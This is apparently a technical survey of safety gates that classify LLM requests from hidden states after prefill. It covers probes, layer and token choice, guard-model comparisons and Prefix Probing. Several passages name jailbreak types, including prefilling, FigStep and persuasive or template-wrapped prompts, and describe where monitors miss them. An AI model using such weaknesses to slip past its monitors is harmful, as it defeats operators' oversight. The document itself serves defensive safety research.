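# Rejecting or rerouting LLM requests from hidden states before generation begins

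## Prompt processing, generation and the place of the gate

A large language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A gate acts between the two stages, when the model holds a detailed numerical representation of the request but the user has received nothing. The gate computes a score from this representation and compares it with a threshold. Depending on the result, the system lets the model answer, returns a refusal or passes the request elsewhere. Operators may want a gate to stop harmful requests or to divert questions the model would probably answer wrongly.

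### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each number into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that represents a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer produces one hidden state per token, so a 4,096-token prompt produces about 131,000 hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model with 32 layers.

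Within a layer, attention passes information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's hidden state. It takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, scales the products and converts them into weights that sum to one. The weighted average of the values feeds into the token's next hidden state.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an attention calculation for the prompt "refund order please". With invented vectors, the query of "please" gives products of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 with the three keys. Scaling these products and converting them to weights gives 0.309 for "refund", 0.440 for "order" and 0.251 for "please". About three quarters of what the last position takes in at this step comes from the two words before it.

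A causal mask gives every later token an attention weight of zero, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. In the prompts "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a neighbour?", the hidden states at "kill" are identical at every layer because the words that separate the meanings come later. The first token can attend only to itself, so it carries no information about the rest of the prompt, as *BOS Summary* (2026) points out. Only the last token can attend to the whole prompt, which is why many gates read only its hidden state.

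The last hidden state may not contain the information a gate needs, however. It is a single vector, and training shaped it for predicting the next token, not for storing a verdict on the request. Some evidence suggests that models do reach decisions this early. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) changed one field in a prompt and then refreshed different parts of the model's stored state. Refreshing the field's own entries hardly changed the model's decision. The information that affected the decision was stored in the tokens after the field, and a linear classifier could recover it from their hidden states before generation began. The experiment covered decisions that depend on a stated field, so it supports the general idea of a gate but doesn't show that harmfulness or a coming error can be detected equally well.

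After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by an output matrix to get one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Another function converts the scores into probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, four candidate tokens score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which become 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. The system then picks one token as the first of its output.

### The key-value cache and the two stages

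Since no token can attend to later ones, the prompt's keys and values stay the same as the answer grows, and the model stores them in the key-value cache (KV cache). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) defines prefill as the stage that fills this cache for the input. During prefill, the model processes all prompt tokens in parallel, which keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy. During decoding, each step takes in one new token, computes its query, key and value, appends the key and value to the cache and outputs the next token. Memory traffic limits decoding speed because every step rereads the model's weights and the cache.

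Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, report that the cache takes 128 KiB per token for Llama-3.1-8B, or 512 MiB for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. Once the model's weights are loaded, a GPU with 24 GB of memory has room for at most 15 such requests, unless the prompts share text. When a gate rejects or reroutes a request, the memory held by that request's cache becomes available for another request.

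The last prompt token's hidden state already determines the probabilities for the first output token, so *PrefillShare* (2026) defines prefill as a function that returns both the cache and that token. "Before generation begins" therefore means before the system releases the first token and runs the next step, since it makes no difference to the user whether that token already exists in memory.

Serving software complicates the picture in ways that affect where a gate can go:

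- Many systems split a long prompt into chunks, so that other users' answers do not stall behind it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Layers*, give 256 or 512 tokens as typical chunk sizes. The last token's hidden state appears only with the last chunk, and a gate that needs it has to wait until then.
- If a prompt begins with text that the system has processed before, such as standing instructions, the system loads the stored keys and values and computes only the remainder. It does not recompute the hidden states of the reused part. A gate that averages over all prompt tokens would miss them, while one that reads the last token would not.
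- Some operators run prefill and decoding on separate machines. According to *SARA* (2026), the cache and the first token then travel from one pool to the other after prefill. A gate on the prefill side can spare a rejected request that transfer.
- Hybrid models replace part of the attention layers with layers that compress the past into a recurrent state of fixed size, as Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, describe. To continue after the gate, such a model needs that state as well as the KV cache.

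"Prefilling" has a second, unrelated meaning. In work on jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse), it means writing the start of the assistant's reply so that the model continues from there. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) uses the word in this sense. The prefill stage happens on every request, whether or not anyone has supplied the start of a reply.

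### Response time

Two measures describe how long a user waits. Time to first token (TTFT) runs from the arrival of the request to the first output token, and it includes any time in a queue as well as prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between the tokens after that. An answer of L tokens has L − 1 such gaps, so the total response time is

T = TTFT + (L − 1) × TPOT.

*Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) uses a slightly different convention. It lists the waiting time separately and multiplies TPOT by the full number of output tokens, which changes little for long answers.

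For a numerical case, Anwar and Keshvadi served Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU with prompts of 4,096 tokens, nine tenths of them shared between requests. In one configuration the median TTFT was 0.468 seconds and the median response time 13.75 seconds. Most requests had a limit of 128 output tokens. If L is 128, these figures imply a TPOT of about 0.105 seconds:

T = 0.468 + 127 × 0.105 ≈ 13.8 seconds.

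A refusal straight after prefill would come within about half a second and avoid about 13 seconds of decoding. With a ten-token answer, the total time is only 1.4 seconds, and a third of that has passed before the gate can act. With a one-token answer, there is no later decoding to avoid. These times are illustrative because they combine medians of different quantities, which need not add up exactly.

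### The gate and its three outcomes

A gate consists of a score, a threshold and an action for each side of the threshold. The score s is a function of the prompt's hidden states, for instance the output of a probe, a small classifier that developers train on the hidden states while the model's own weights stay fixed. If s falls below the threshold τ, the request passes. If s reaches τ, the system intervenes. Three outcomes are possible:

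1. **Continue.** The model decodes from the cache it has just filled. Apart from the cost of the score itself, the request proceeds as if there were no gate.
2. **Refuse.** The system discards the cache and returns a refusal, often a fixed text.
3. **Reroute.** The system hands the request to a fallback, which may be another model, a document search, a stricter check or a person. A different model generally has to process the prompt again, since keys and values depend on the weights that produced them.

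A single threshold separates only two outcomes, so a system that answers some requests, refuses others and reroutes the rest needs a second threshold or a second score. For example, it could refuse requests that score high for harm and send those that score high for expected error to a stronger model. The action is also a separate design choice from the score, so a strict operator could refuse the requests a probe flags, while a lenient one could use the same probe and send them to review.

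### Four positions for a safety check

A gate after prefill is one of four places where a check can stand.

| Position | What it can use | Earliest action | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier before the model | The text of the request | Before prefill | The classifier has run; the main model has done no work |
| Gate after prefill | The prompt's hidden states in the model that would answer | Before the first token reaches the user | Prefill is complete |
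| Monitor during decoding | The request and the answer so far, as text or as hidden states | After the first output tokens | The user may have read part of the answer |
| Check on the finished answer | The request and the whole answer | After the last token | All decoding is complete; the user has seen the answer unless the system held it back |

A gate at either of the first two positions is limited because it has no answer to examine. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and labelled the 41,944 resulting prompt-response pairs by whether the response complied with a malicious intent. Those labels agreed with the prompts' original labels in only 50.46 per cent of cases. About 53 per cent of the prompts were labelled malicious,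 but only 3.66 per cent of the responses were harmful, mostly because the models responded safely to the prompts marked malicious. The disagreement rate exaggerates how often a competent reader of the prompt would be wrong, because the two sets of labels also differ in definition. Several source datasets mark prompt injections (text that tries to override a system's instructions), which are not the same as requests for harmful content.

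The variation between models matters more for the choice between a text classifier and a gate. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. A classifier whose only input is the request must give the same verdict whichever model will answer. A gate takes its input from the model that is about to answer, so it could in principle detect that model's own tendency to comply. Whether it does depends partly on whether its training labels record that a request is harmful or that the model would comply with it.

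Monitors that run during decoding can judge the answer, but only the part generated so far. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), the developers' own report on such a monitor, describes two errors specific to this stage. The monitor may stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or it may stop a harmful one after the user has already read the harmful part. The report also found that an early version largely judged the prompt and ignored the answer. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, it classified both correctly in only 13.9 per cent of pairs. A check that runs during decoding can therefore still behave like a prompt classifier. Some monitors, including *Kelp* (2025), reuse the model's hidden states as a gate does, and differ from it only in when they read them.

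In tests by Mishra and colleagues, classifiers given only the first 30 per cent of a response reached roughly 85 to 95 per cent of the score they achieved with the whole response. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall, both of which are defined in the next paragraphs. Waiting for the rest of the response adds little accuracy, but it is the only way to catch harm that first appears near the end.

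### Measuring errors

Four measures recur in the evidence on gates. Call a request positive if the gate ought to stop it. For a safety gate that means a harmful request, and for a gate that predicts errors it means a question the model would get wrong. Suppose that 10,000 requests arrive and 400 of them are positive:

| | Gate flags | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 360 | 40 | 400 |
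| Acceptable | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 840 | 9,160 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of positive requests that the gate flags (360 of 400, or 90 per cent). The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable requests that it flags (480 of 9,600, or 5 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are positive (360 of 840, or 43 per cent), so more than half of the requests this gate stops are acceptable, even though both rates look good.

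Precision depends on how common positive requests are. If half of the 10,000 were positive and the two rates stayed the same, the gate would flag 4,500 of them along with 250 acceptable ones, and precision would be 95 per cent. Test sets often contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, while real traffic usually does not, so a precision figure from such a set says little about deployment. Mishra and colleagues kept harmful pairs at about 3.6 per cent of their test data. Four of their five trained text classifiers, when they had the prompt alone, reached a precision of 0.46 to 0.49. (The training had included the responses. A classifier trained on prompts only might do better.)

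AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates positive requests from acceptable ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive request scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. For example, if two positive requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and three acceptable ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the positive request scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike precision, AUROC does not change with the proportion of positive requests. However, it does not show where to set the threshold, and two gates with the same AUROC can have quite different true-positive rates at the low false-positive rates that a public service would tolerate.

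## How a probe reads the prompt's hidden states

A probe turns hidden states into the score that the gate compares with its threshold. The calculation is short. Probes differ mainly in which layer and token they read, how they combine several layers or tokens, and what their training labels record.

### The linear probe

A linear probe takes one hidden state h and computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

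The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The result p is the estimated probability that the request is positive. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but three are enough to follow the arithmetic. Let h = (0.8, −0.2, 1.1), w = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and b = −1.2. Then

w · h + b = 1.2 − 0.1 + 1.1 − 1.2 = 1.0, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73.

The value before the sigmoid, here 1.0, is called the logit. A threshold of 0.5 on p corresponds to a logit of 0, and a threshold of 0.9 to a logit of about 2.2. The gate would therefore flag this request at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

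Developers fit w and b to prompts with known labels. For each prompt, the loss is −ln p if the label is positive and −ln(1 − p) if it is acceptable. In the example, p = 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31 if the label is positive and 1.31, about four times as much, if it is acceptable. Because the model's weights stay fixed, developers can run the model on the training prompts once, store the hidden states and train many probes on them.

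The probability also depends on the mix of requests in the training data. Suppose half of the training prompts were positive, but only 4 per cent of real traffic is, as in the earlier example of 10,000 requests. If nothing else differs, correcting for this difference adds ln(0.04/0.96) ≈ −3.2 to the logit. The example's logit falls from 1.0 to −2.2, and its probability from 0.73 to 0.10. Operators do better to treat the output as a ranking score than as the chance of harm, and to set the threshold using realistic traffic.

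### Small neural networks

A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary between the two classes. Suppose one number in the hidden state is near zero for acceptable requests, strongly positive for one kind of harmful request and strongly negative for another. No single weight on that number can separate both harmful kinds from the acceptable requests. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can separate them because each of its intermediate units passes a weighted sum through a nonlinear function. One unit can respond to large positive values and another to large negative ones.

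The extra flexibility of an MLP does not always help. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, trained linear and MLP probes to separate requests that call for a refusal from ordinary instructions. Their MLP had two intermediate layers of 16 units each. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best linear probe and the best MLP in the first half of the model both reached 99.34 per cent accuracy.

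Some probes are much larger. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) put a six-layer MLP on the final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B. They give its size as 12.6 million parameters, although the layer dimensions they list add up to about 13.9 million. A linear probe on the same hidden state would have 4,097 parameters. They did not report results for a linear probe, so their results don't show whether the task needed the larger network.

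### Which layer

Collu and colleagues trained a separate probe on the last prompt token after every layer of three models. The accuracies of the linear probes, in per cent, show how early the two classes separate:

| Layer | Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B (36 layers) | Qwen-3.6-27B (64 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| 5 | 95.8 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
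| 17 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| 28 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 |

The two classes were almost equal in size, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The high figures for layer 1 are surprising because the last token has by then drawn on the rest of the prompt only once, when the other tokens' vectors still mostly represented separate words. Vocabulary alone probably distinguishes most of these test prompts, so the test is easier than telling apart two requests that use the same words.

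From about the middle of each network onwards, accuracy is so high that it hardly helps in choosing a layer. Collu and colleagues also compared the layers on the same test prompts they used for the final figures, so they treat the highest accuracy as a description of the layers, not as an unbiased estimate for a chosen probe. To get an unbiased estimate, a developer has to choose the layer using one set of prompts and measure the probe's accuracy on another.

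Layers matter more on harder data. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, fitted a linear probe to each layer of Qwen3-4B and averaged the results over seven safety datasets. They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The middle layers did better than the final one, peaking at about 79 per cent. Jiao and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers hold abstract features such as malicious intent, while the last layers convert the representation into a prediction of the next token. If that is right, the final layer is convenient to read but not the best choice. Khatri and colleagues read only the final layer and name this as a limitation.

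### Which token

Chat models receive the user's request inside a template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The last prompt token therefore usually belongs to the template, and the user's last word comes a few tokens earlier. Both positions can attend to the whole request, and both hidden states exist when prefill ends.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the two positions in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They first found that the models refused fewer harmful prompts when the template tokens after the request were left out. The refusal rate fell from 96 to 58.9 per cent in Llama-3-8B, and from 98 or more to between 81 and 86 per cent in the other two models.

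They then computed the average hidden state of two groups, harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it accepted. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, they compared these averages with the hidden states of harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. At the user's last token, these prompts were on average closer to the group that matched their harmfulness, but at the last template token they were closer to the group that matched the model's response. In Llama-2-7B, the pattern at the template token appeared only in the later layers.

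The finding matters for any final-token probe trained on "harmful" and "harmless" labels. Harmfulness and refusal coincide on most training prompts, so the probe can fit its labels by detecting that the model is about to refuse. It would then tend to let through harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

A third option is to pool the hidden states of all prompt tokens, either by averaging them or by taking the maximum of each coordinate. Pooling does not depend on one position, but a short harmful passage contributes little to the average of a long prompt. The loss is only partial, because later tokens attend to the passage and carry some of its content. Pooling also misses any opening text that the system loads from a cache.

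### Combining tokens and layers

The probe in Meyoyan and Del Corro's *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) learns from training data which tokens and layers matter. It first condenses all the tokens in each layer into one vector, then condenses the layer vectors into a single one for a linear classifier. Meyoyan and Del Corro tested three ways of doing this condensing.

**Direct pooling** takes the average or maximum, so only the final classifier needs training.

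**The scoring gate** uses a learned vector w to score each vector xᵢ as sᵢ = tanh(w · xᵢ). It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, then takes the weighted average of the vectors. If w · x is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.5 for three tokens, their scores are 0.20, 0.91 and −0.46, and their weights are 0.28, 0.57 and 0.15. Each layer has its own w, and another w combines the layers' averages. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,072 numbers, the gate has about 92,000 parameters.

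**Self-attention** compares the vectors with one another, as a layer of the language model does, and then pools the result. It works with much shorter vectors to save computation, but it still has about 35 million parameters.

The scoring gate's formula limits how selective it can be. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the largest weight can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the smallest, so no token in a 512-token prompt can receive more than about 1.4 per cent of the total weight. The gate is therefore closer to averaging all the tokens than to picking out a decisive phrase. The self-attention probe has no such limit, which may partly explain why it did better.

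The F1 scores, in per cent, come from two datasets of labelled prompts. ToxicChat has about 10,000 real user prompts, and WildGuardMix has about 89,000 partly synthetic examples, including jailbreaks.

| Way of condensing | Trained and tested on ToxicChat | Trained and tested on WildGuardMix | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
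| Scoring gate | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

The last column is the most relevant to a deployed gate, whose requests will not match the training data. On ToxicChat, the pooled probe scored 20 points lower when trained on the other dataset, and the self-attention probe scored 12 points lower, so learned selection helped most when the data changed. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that such probes may still fail without any visible sign on new kinds of harm and new jailbreaks, and that they cannot adapt without retraining.

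The ranking of the three methods on ToxicChat also held for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two models that use only part of their weights for each token. The self-attention probe reached 86.2 and 83.8 per cent respectively. All three models use roughly 3 billion parameters per token, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ranking holds for models that use many more.

The learned layer weights varied with the prompt. For toxic prompts that the scoring gate classified correctly, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28. For correctly classified harmless prompts, most of it fell on the last two layers. When the gate misclassified a prompt, the weights resembled those for the class it had predicted. A probe that reads only one layer would miss some of this evidence.

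SIREN, the system that Jiao and colleagues built, selects individual numbers within the hidden states before it combines layers:

1. It averages each layer's hidden states over all tokens.
2. It fits a linear probe to each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
3. It ranks the numbers in each layer by the size of their weights and keeps the smallest set whose share of the total exceeds a chosen limit. If four numbers have shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the limit is 0.6, it keeps the first two.
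4. It multiplies the kept numbers by a layer weight, (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min), where f is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0.
5. It joins the numbers from all layers and passes them to an MLP.

In Llama-3.2-1B, a limit of 0.6 kept 571 of 32,706 numbers and gave an average F1 of 84.0 per cent. A limit of 0.9 kept 4,214 and gave 85.8 per cent, about the same as keeping them all. So most of the usable information is in a small part of the hidden states. The layer weights added about 1.3 points compared with equal weights.

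On Qwen3-4B, the full system scored about 8 points higher than the best single-layer probe. Jiao and colleagues attribute this gain to combining layers. However, the single-layer probes were linear and the combined classifier was an MLP, so some of the gain may come from using an MLP.

### A refusal direction in the vocabulary

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) developed *HiddenDetect* for models that take both images and text. It measures how strongly a hidden state points towards words typical of a refusal, without using a trained probe.

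HiddenDetect applies the model's output matrix, normally used only after the last layer, to the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer. It then compares each layer's token scores with a refusal vector, which has a 1 for each of about twenty chosen tokens, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a 0 for every other token. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

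For example, in an invented vocabulary of five tokens ("sorry", "illegal", "sure", "cake" and "the"), the refusal vector is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). A hidden state that gives these tokens the scores (3, 1, 0, 1, 2) has a cosine similarity to that vector of 4 / (√15 × √2) ≈ 0.73, while one that gives (0, −1, 3, 2, 1) has a similarity of −0.18. The values are far smaller in a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. In the paper's illustration, they peak at 0.020 for a malicious query and 0.007 for a harmless one.

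To choose which layers to use, Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe prompts through the model and computed the average difference in similarity at each layer. They kept the range from the first to the last layer whose difference exceeded that of the model's final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this range was layers 16 to 29. The score for a new request is the area under its similarity curve across the range.

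HiddenDetect's average AUROC over four test sets was 0.922 on LLaVA, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. On the LLaVA tests, GPT-4V, a separate and much larger model used as a judge, reached 0.752, and the best of the other methods in the main comparison reached 0.798. The comparison included no model fine-tuned specifically for moderation, so it doesn't show how HiddenDetect would compare with one.

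HiddenDetect needs no gradient training, but its setup used examples that resemble the test data. One of the six unsafe prompts shows an image of a numbered list with empty items and asks the model to fill them in. FigStep, the attack behind two of the four test sets, uses the same format. Layer choice also had a large effect. On the FigStep images, AUROC was 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502, about chance, with only the unselected layers.

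The harmless examples for the image tests came from MM-Vet, a collection of ordinary visual questions. They differ from the attacks in form as well as intent, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the form. XSTest is harder because it includes safe prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. The AUROC on XSTest was 0.868 for LLaVA and 0.762 for Qwen-VL.

### Labels and the three targets

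A safety probe may predict whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse it, or whether the model is about to comply with a harmful request. The first depends on the request and the usage policy, while the other two also depend on the model.

| Case | Request is harmful | Model will refuse | Model will comply with a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | yes | yes | no |
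| Harmful, answered | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless, refused | no | yes | no |
| Harmless, answered | no | no | no |

A gate that predicts refusal can save the compute needed to write the refusal, but it lets through the harmful requests that the model would answer and blocks the harmless ones that the model would wrongly refuse. A gate that predicts harm can catch harmful requests whether or not the model would refuse them. A gate that predicts harmful compliance focuses on the harmful requests that the model would answer, where intervention changes the outcome.

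A probe's training labels determine what it can learn to predict. Labels for harm come from human annotators or from a model that judges the request against a policy. Labels for refusal require the model's actual responses, which Zhao and colleagues searched for common phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Labels for harmful compliance require a judgement of each answer and have to be collected again for each model. Tests by Mishra and colleagues showed that examples of harmful compliance are also scarce. The probes described in this section are not trained to predict it. The formula is the same for all these targets and for predicting whether an answer will be wrong.

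A probe's name can differ from the target it learned. Collu and colleagues call theirs a refusal probe. They gathered 3,620 prompts from five collections of harmful requests, along with harmless ones from the instruction dataset Alpaca. To remove harmful prompts that do not cause refusals, they gave these prompts to an aligned model and had a second model judge the result. But in the instructions they print, they ask the judge whether a prompt violates usage policies. Another language model then rewrote pairs of prompts, giving harmful requests the style of harmless ones and the reverse, bringing the total to 9,982. They used the same labels for all three models they tested.

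One of the three models, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, is a moderation model that outputs a safety verdict. The probe was as accurate on it as on the two models that answer users. The accuracy of about 99 per cent is therefore better evidence that a probe can distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions than that it can predict what a particular model will do. Collu and colleagues note that models differ in what they refuse, so the label depends partly on the model.

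Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts at the last token of the user's message. They computed a refusal direction the same way, using refused and accepted prompts at the last template token. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless prompts could make the model refuse them, so this test alone did not distinguish the two directions.

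They therefore added a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for harmless prompts. Adding the harmfulness direction switched these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama-2-7B. The experiment is persuasive for these three models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it relies on one-word answers to a fixed question.

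### Comparison with separate guard models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Unlike a probe, it has to do its own processing of the text. Several probes score about as well as guard models, but the comparisons often favour the probe because it is tested on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on. The table gives F1 in per cent.

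| Probe | Test data | Probe's score | Guard model's score | Probe's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyoyan and Del Corro, self-attention | ToxicChat | 84.5 | 82.2 (ToxicChat-T5) | Same dataset |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro, self-attention | WildGuardMix | 88.6 | 88.9 (WildGuard) | Same dataset |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro, self-attention | ToxicChat | 72.9 | 70.8 (WildGuard) | WildGuardMix |
| Khatri and colleagues | AEGIS 2.0 | 83.5 | 81.9 (WildGuard) | Same dataset |
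| Jiao and colleagues, on Qwen3-4B | Average of seven datasets | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard-4B) | Same seven datasets |
| Jiao and colleagues, on Llama-3.1-8B | Average of seven datasets | 86.3 | 77.0 (LlamaGuard3-8B) | Same seven datasets |

Scores from different rows are not directly comparable. Jiao and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and acceptable requests. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the gate has an F1 of 0.58 for harmful requests and 0.97 for acceptable ones, which gives a macro F1 of 0.78.

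Meyoyan and Del Corro's two comparisons with WildGuard come closest to equal conditions, since the same team developed WildGuard and WildGuardMix. The probe scored almost as high as WildGuard on WildGuardMix and slightly higher on ToxicChat. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter model can therefore nearly match a 7-billion-parameter guard model on familiar data, and its performance drops no more than the guard's on one unfamiliar dataset. These results are encouraging, but the evidence about unfamiliar data comes from a single pair of datasets.

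Khatri and colleagues took the guard models' scores from earlier publications instead of running the models themselves. They report an F1 of 99.1 per cent on WildJailbreak, but they used only its plain requests, not the adversarial ones, so the figure does not measure how well the probe detects jailbreaks. On BeaverTails, their probe scored 82.7 per cent, against 84.4 for WildGuard and 89.9 for the best guard model. They point out that BeaverTails assesses the harmfulness of answers, which do not yet exist when a gate runs before generation.

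SIREN's lead is harder to interpret because its developers trained it on the training portions of all seven test datasets, about 237,000 examples, but used the guard models as released. They also applied SIREN to the guard models' hidden states. With LlamaGuard3-8B, this raised the average from 77.0 per cent for the guard's own written verdict to 87.1, so the hidden states contained the information needed for a much better score by these datasets' standards. The gain may come from reading the internal layers or from training on the datasets' own labels. Fine-tuning LlamaGuard3 on the same examples would help to separate the two explanations.

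Jiao and colleagues ran one test on a dataset absent from training, Think, which contains reasoning texts that models wrote in response to harmful prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter pair, SIREN's F1 was on average 11.2 points higher than the guard's. This shows some ability to generalise to model-written text, but the test did not cover new kinds of user request.

Zhao and colleagues used far less training data. Their Latent Guard averages the hidden states at the user's last token separately for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It scores a new request by taking its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the harmless average, then averaging this difference over all layers. It classifies the request as harmful if the score is positive. They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 on separate test sets containing only prompts that the main model had handled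 wrongly.

Latent Guard correctly classified 42 to 75 per cent of jailbreaks that use persuasive language, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 18 per cent for Llama Guard 3. For harmless requests that the model had refused, Latent Guard classified 79 to 100 per cent correctly, compared with 50 to 84 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard did worse on Qwen2-7B with jailbreaks that wrap the request in a prepared text, classifying 53.5 per cent correctly compared with Llama Guard 3's 91.4 per cent. Zhao and colleagues tested only prompts that the main model had got wrong, so their results cover difficult cases and don't include a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic.

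## Running test tokens on top of the cached prompt

A probe reads what the model computed while processing the prompt. Another approach runs a few test tokens after the prompt, gets a score from their output and then discards them. Each test token has its own query and can attend to the whole cached prompt, so it may gather information that the last prompt token did not. Some methods use fixed phrases as test tokens, while others train a special token.

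### Why the answer stays the same

The causal mask prevents test tokens from changing the prompt's hidden states, keys and values. After computing the score, the system deletes the test tokens' entries from the KV cache and starts decoding from the output of the last prompt token. The first answer token takes the first test token's position and can attend only to the prompt.

The cache can be reused only if the same weights produced it from the same tokens in the same positions. Adding a question such as "Is this request harmful?" after the request therefore takes little extra computation, but putting it before the request changes every later hidden state, so the model has to process the request again.

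In hybrid models, a test token changes the recurrent state without adding a separate entry that can be deleted, so the system has to copy the state before the test and restore it afterwards.

Even in an attention-only model, the answer is identical only in exact arithmetic. GPUs round their results, and the rounding can depend on how the software groups the tokens. In a control experiment in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026), a model answered 120 maths questions from its own recomputed cache, which changed whether the answer was correct for 3 of them. Rajput did not trace the cause, but small numerical differences are a plausible explanation.

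### Prefix Probing

In *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the test tokens are possible openings of the reply, which the paper calls prefixes. Some are agreements to help ("Sure!") and others are refusals ("I can't help"). If the model gives the refusals a higher probability than the agreements, the request is probably harmful. The method uses only the model's output probabilities and doesn't read the hidden states directly.

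The openings come from a search that developers run once for each model:

1. Take 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts.
2. Build candidate openings token by token, using tokens that the model considers likely.
3. For each candidate, compute its average log-probability per token after the harmless prompts and subtract the average after the harmful ones.
4. Keep the candidates with the largest differences in either direction, extend them and repeat up to a maximum length.
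5. Remove redundant candidates by hand, then keep five agreeing openings (positive difference) and five refusing ones (negative difference).

When a request x arrives, the system runs each opening after the cached prompt. For an opening of L tokens t₁ … t_L, it computes

ℓ = (1/L) × [ln p(t₁ | x) + ln p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + ln p(t_L | x, t₁ … t_{L−1})].

The score is the mean ℓ of the refusing openings minus the mean ℓ of the agreeing ones. The gate flags the request if the score exceeds a threshold.

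An invented example has one refusing opening and one agreeing opening, each three tokens long. The model gives the refusing tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so ℓ = (−0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11) / 3 = −0.34. It gives the agreeing tokens 0.02, 0.6 and 0.7, so ℓ = (−3.91 − 0.51 − 0.36) / 3 = −1.59. The score is −0.34 + 1.59 = 1.25, and the first tokens contribute 1.07 of it.

Since prefill already yields the first token's probability, an opening of L tokens needs only L − 1 test tokens, and a one-token opening needs none. Several openings the search found are single tokens, such as "Sure" and "I", so in principle part of the score takes almost no extra compute.

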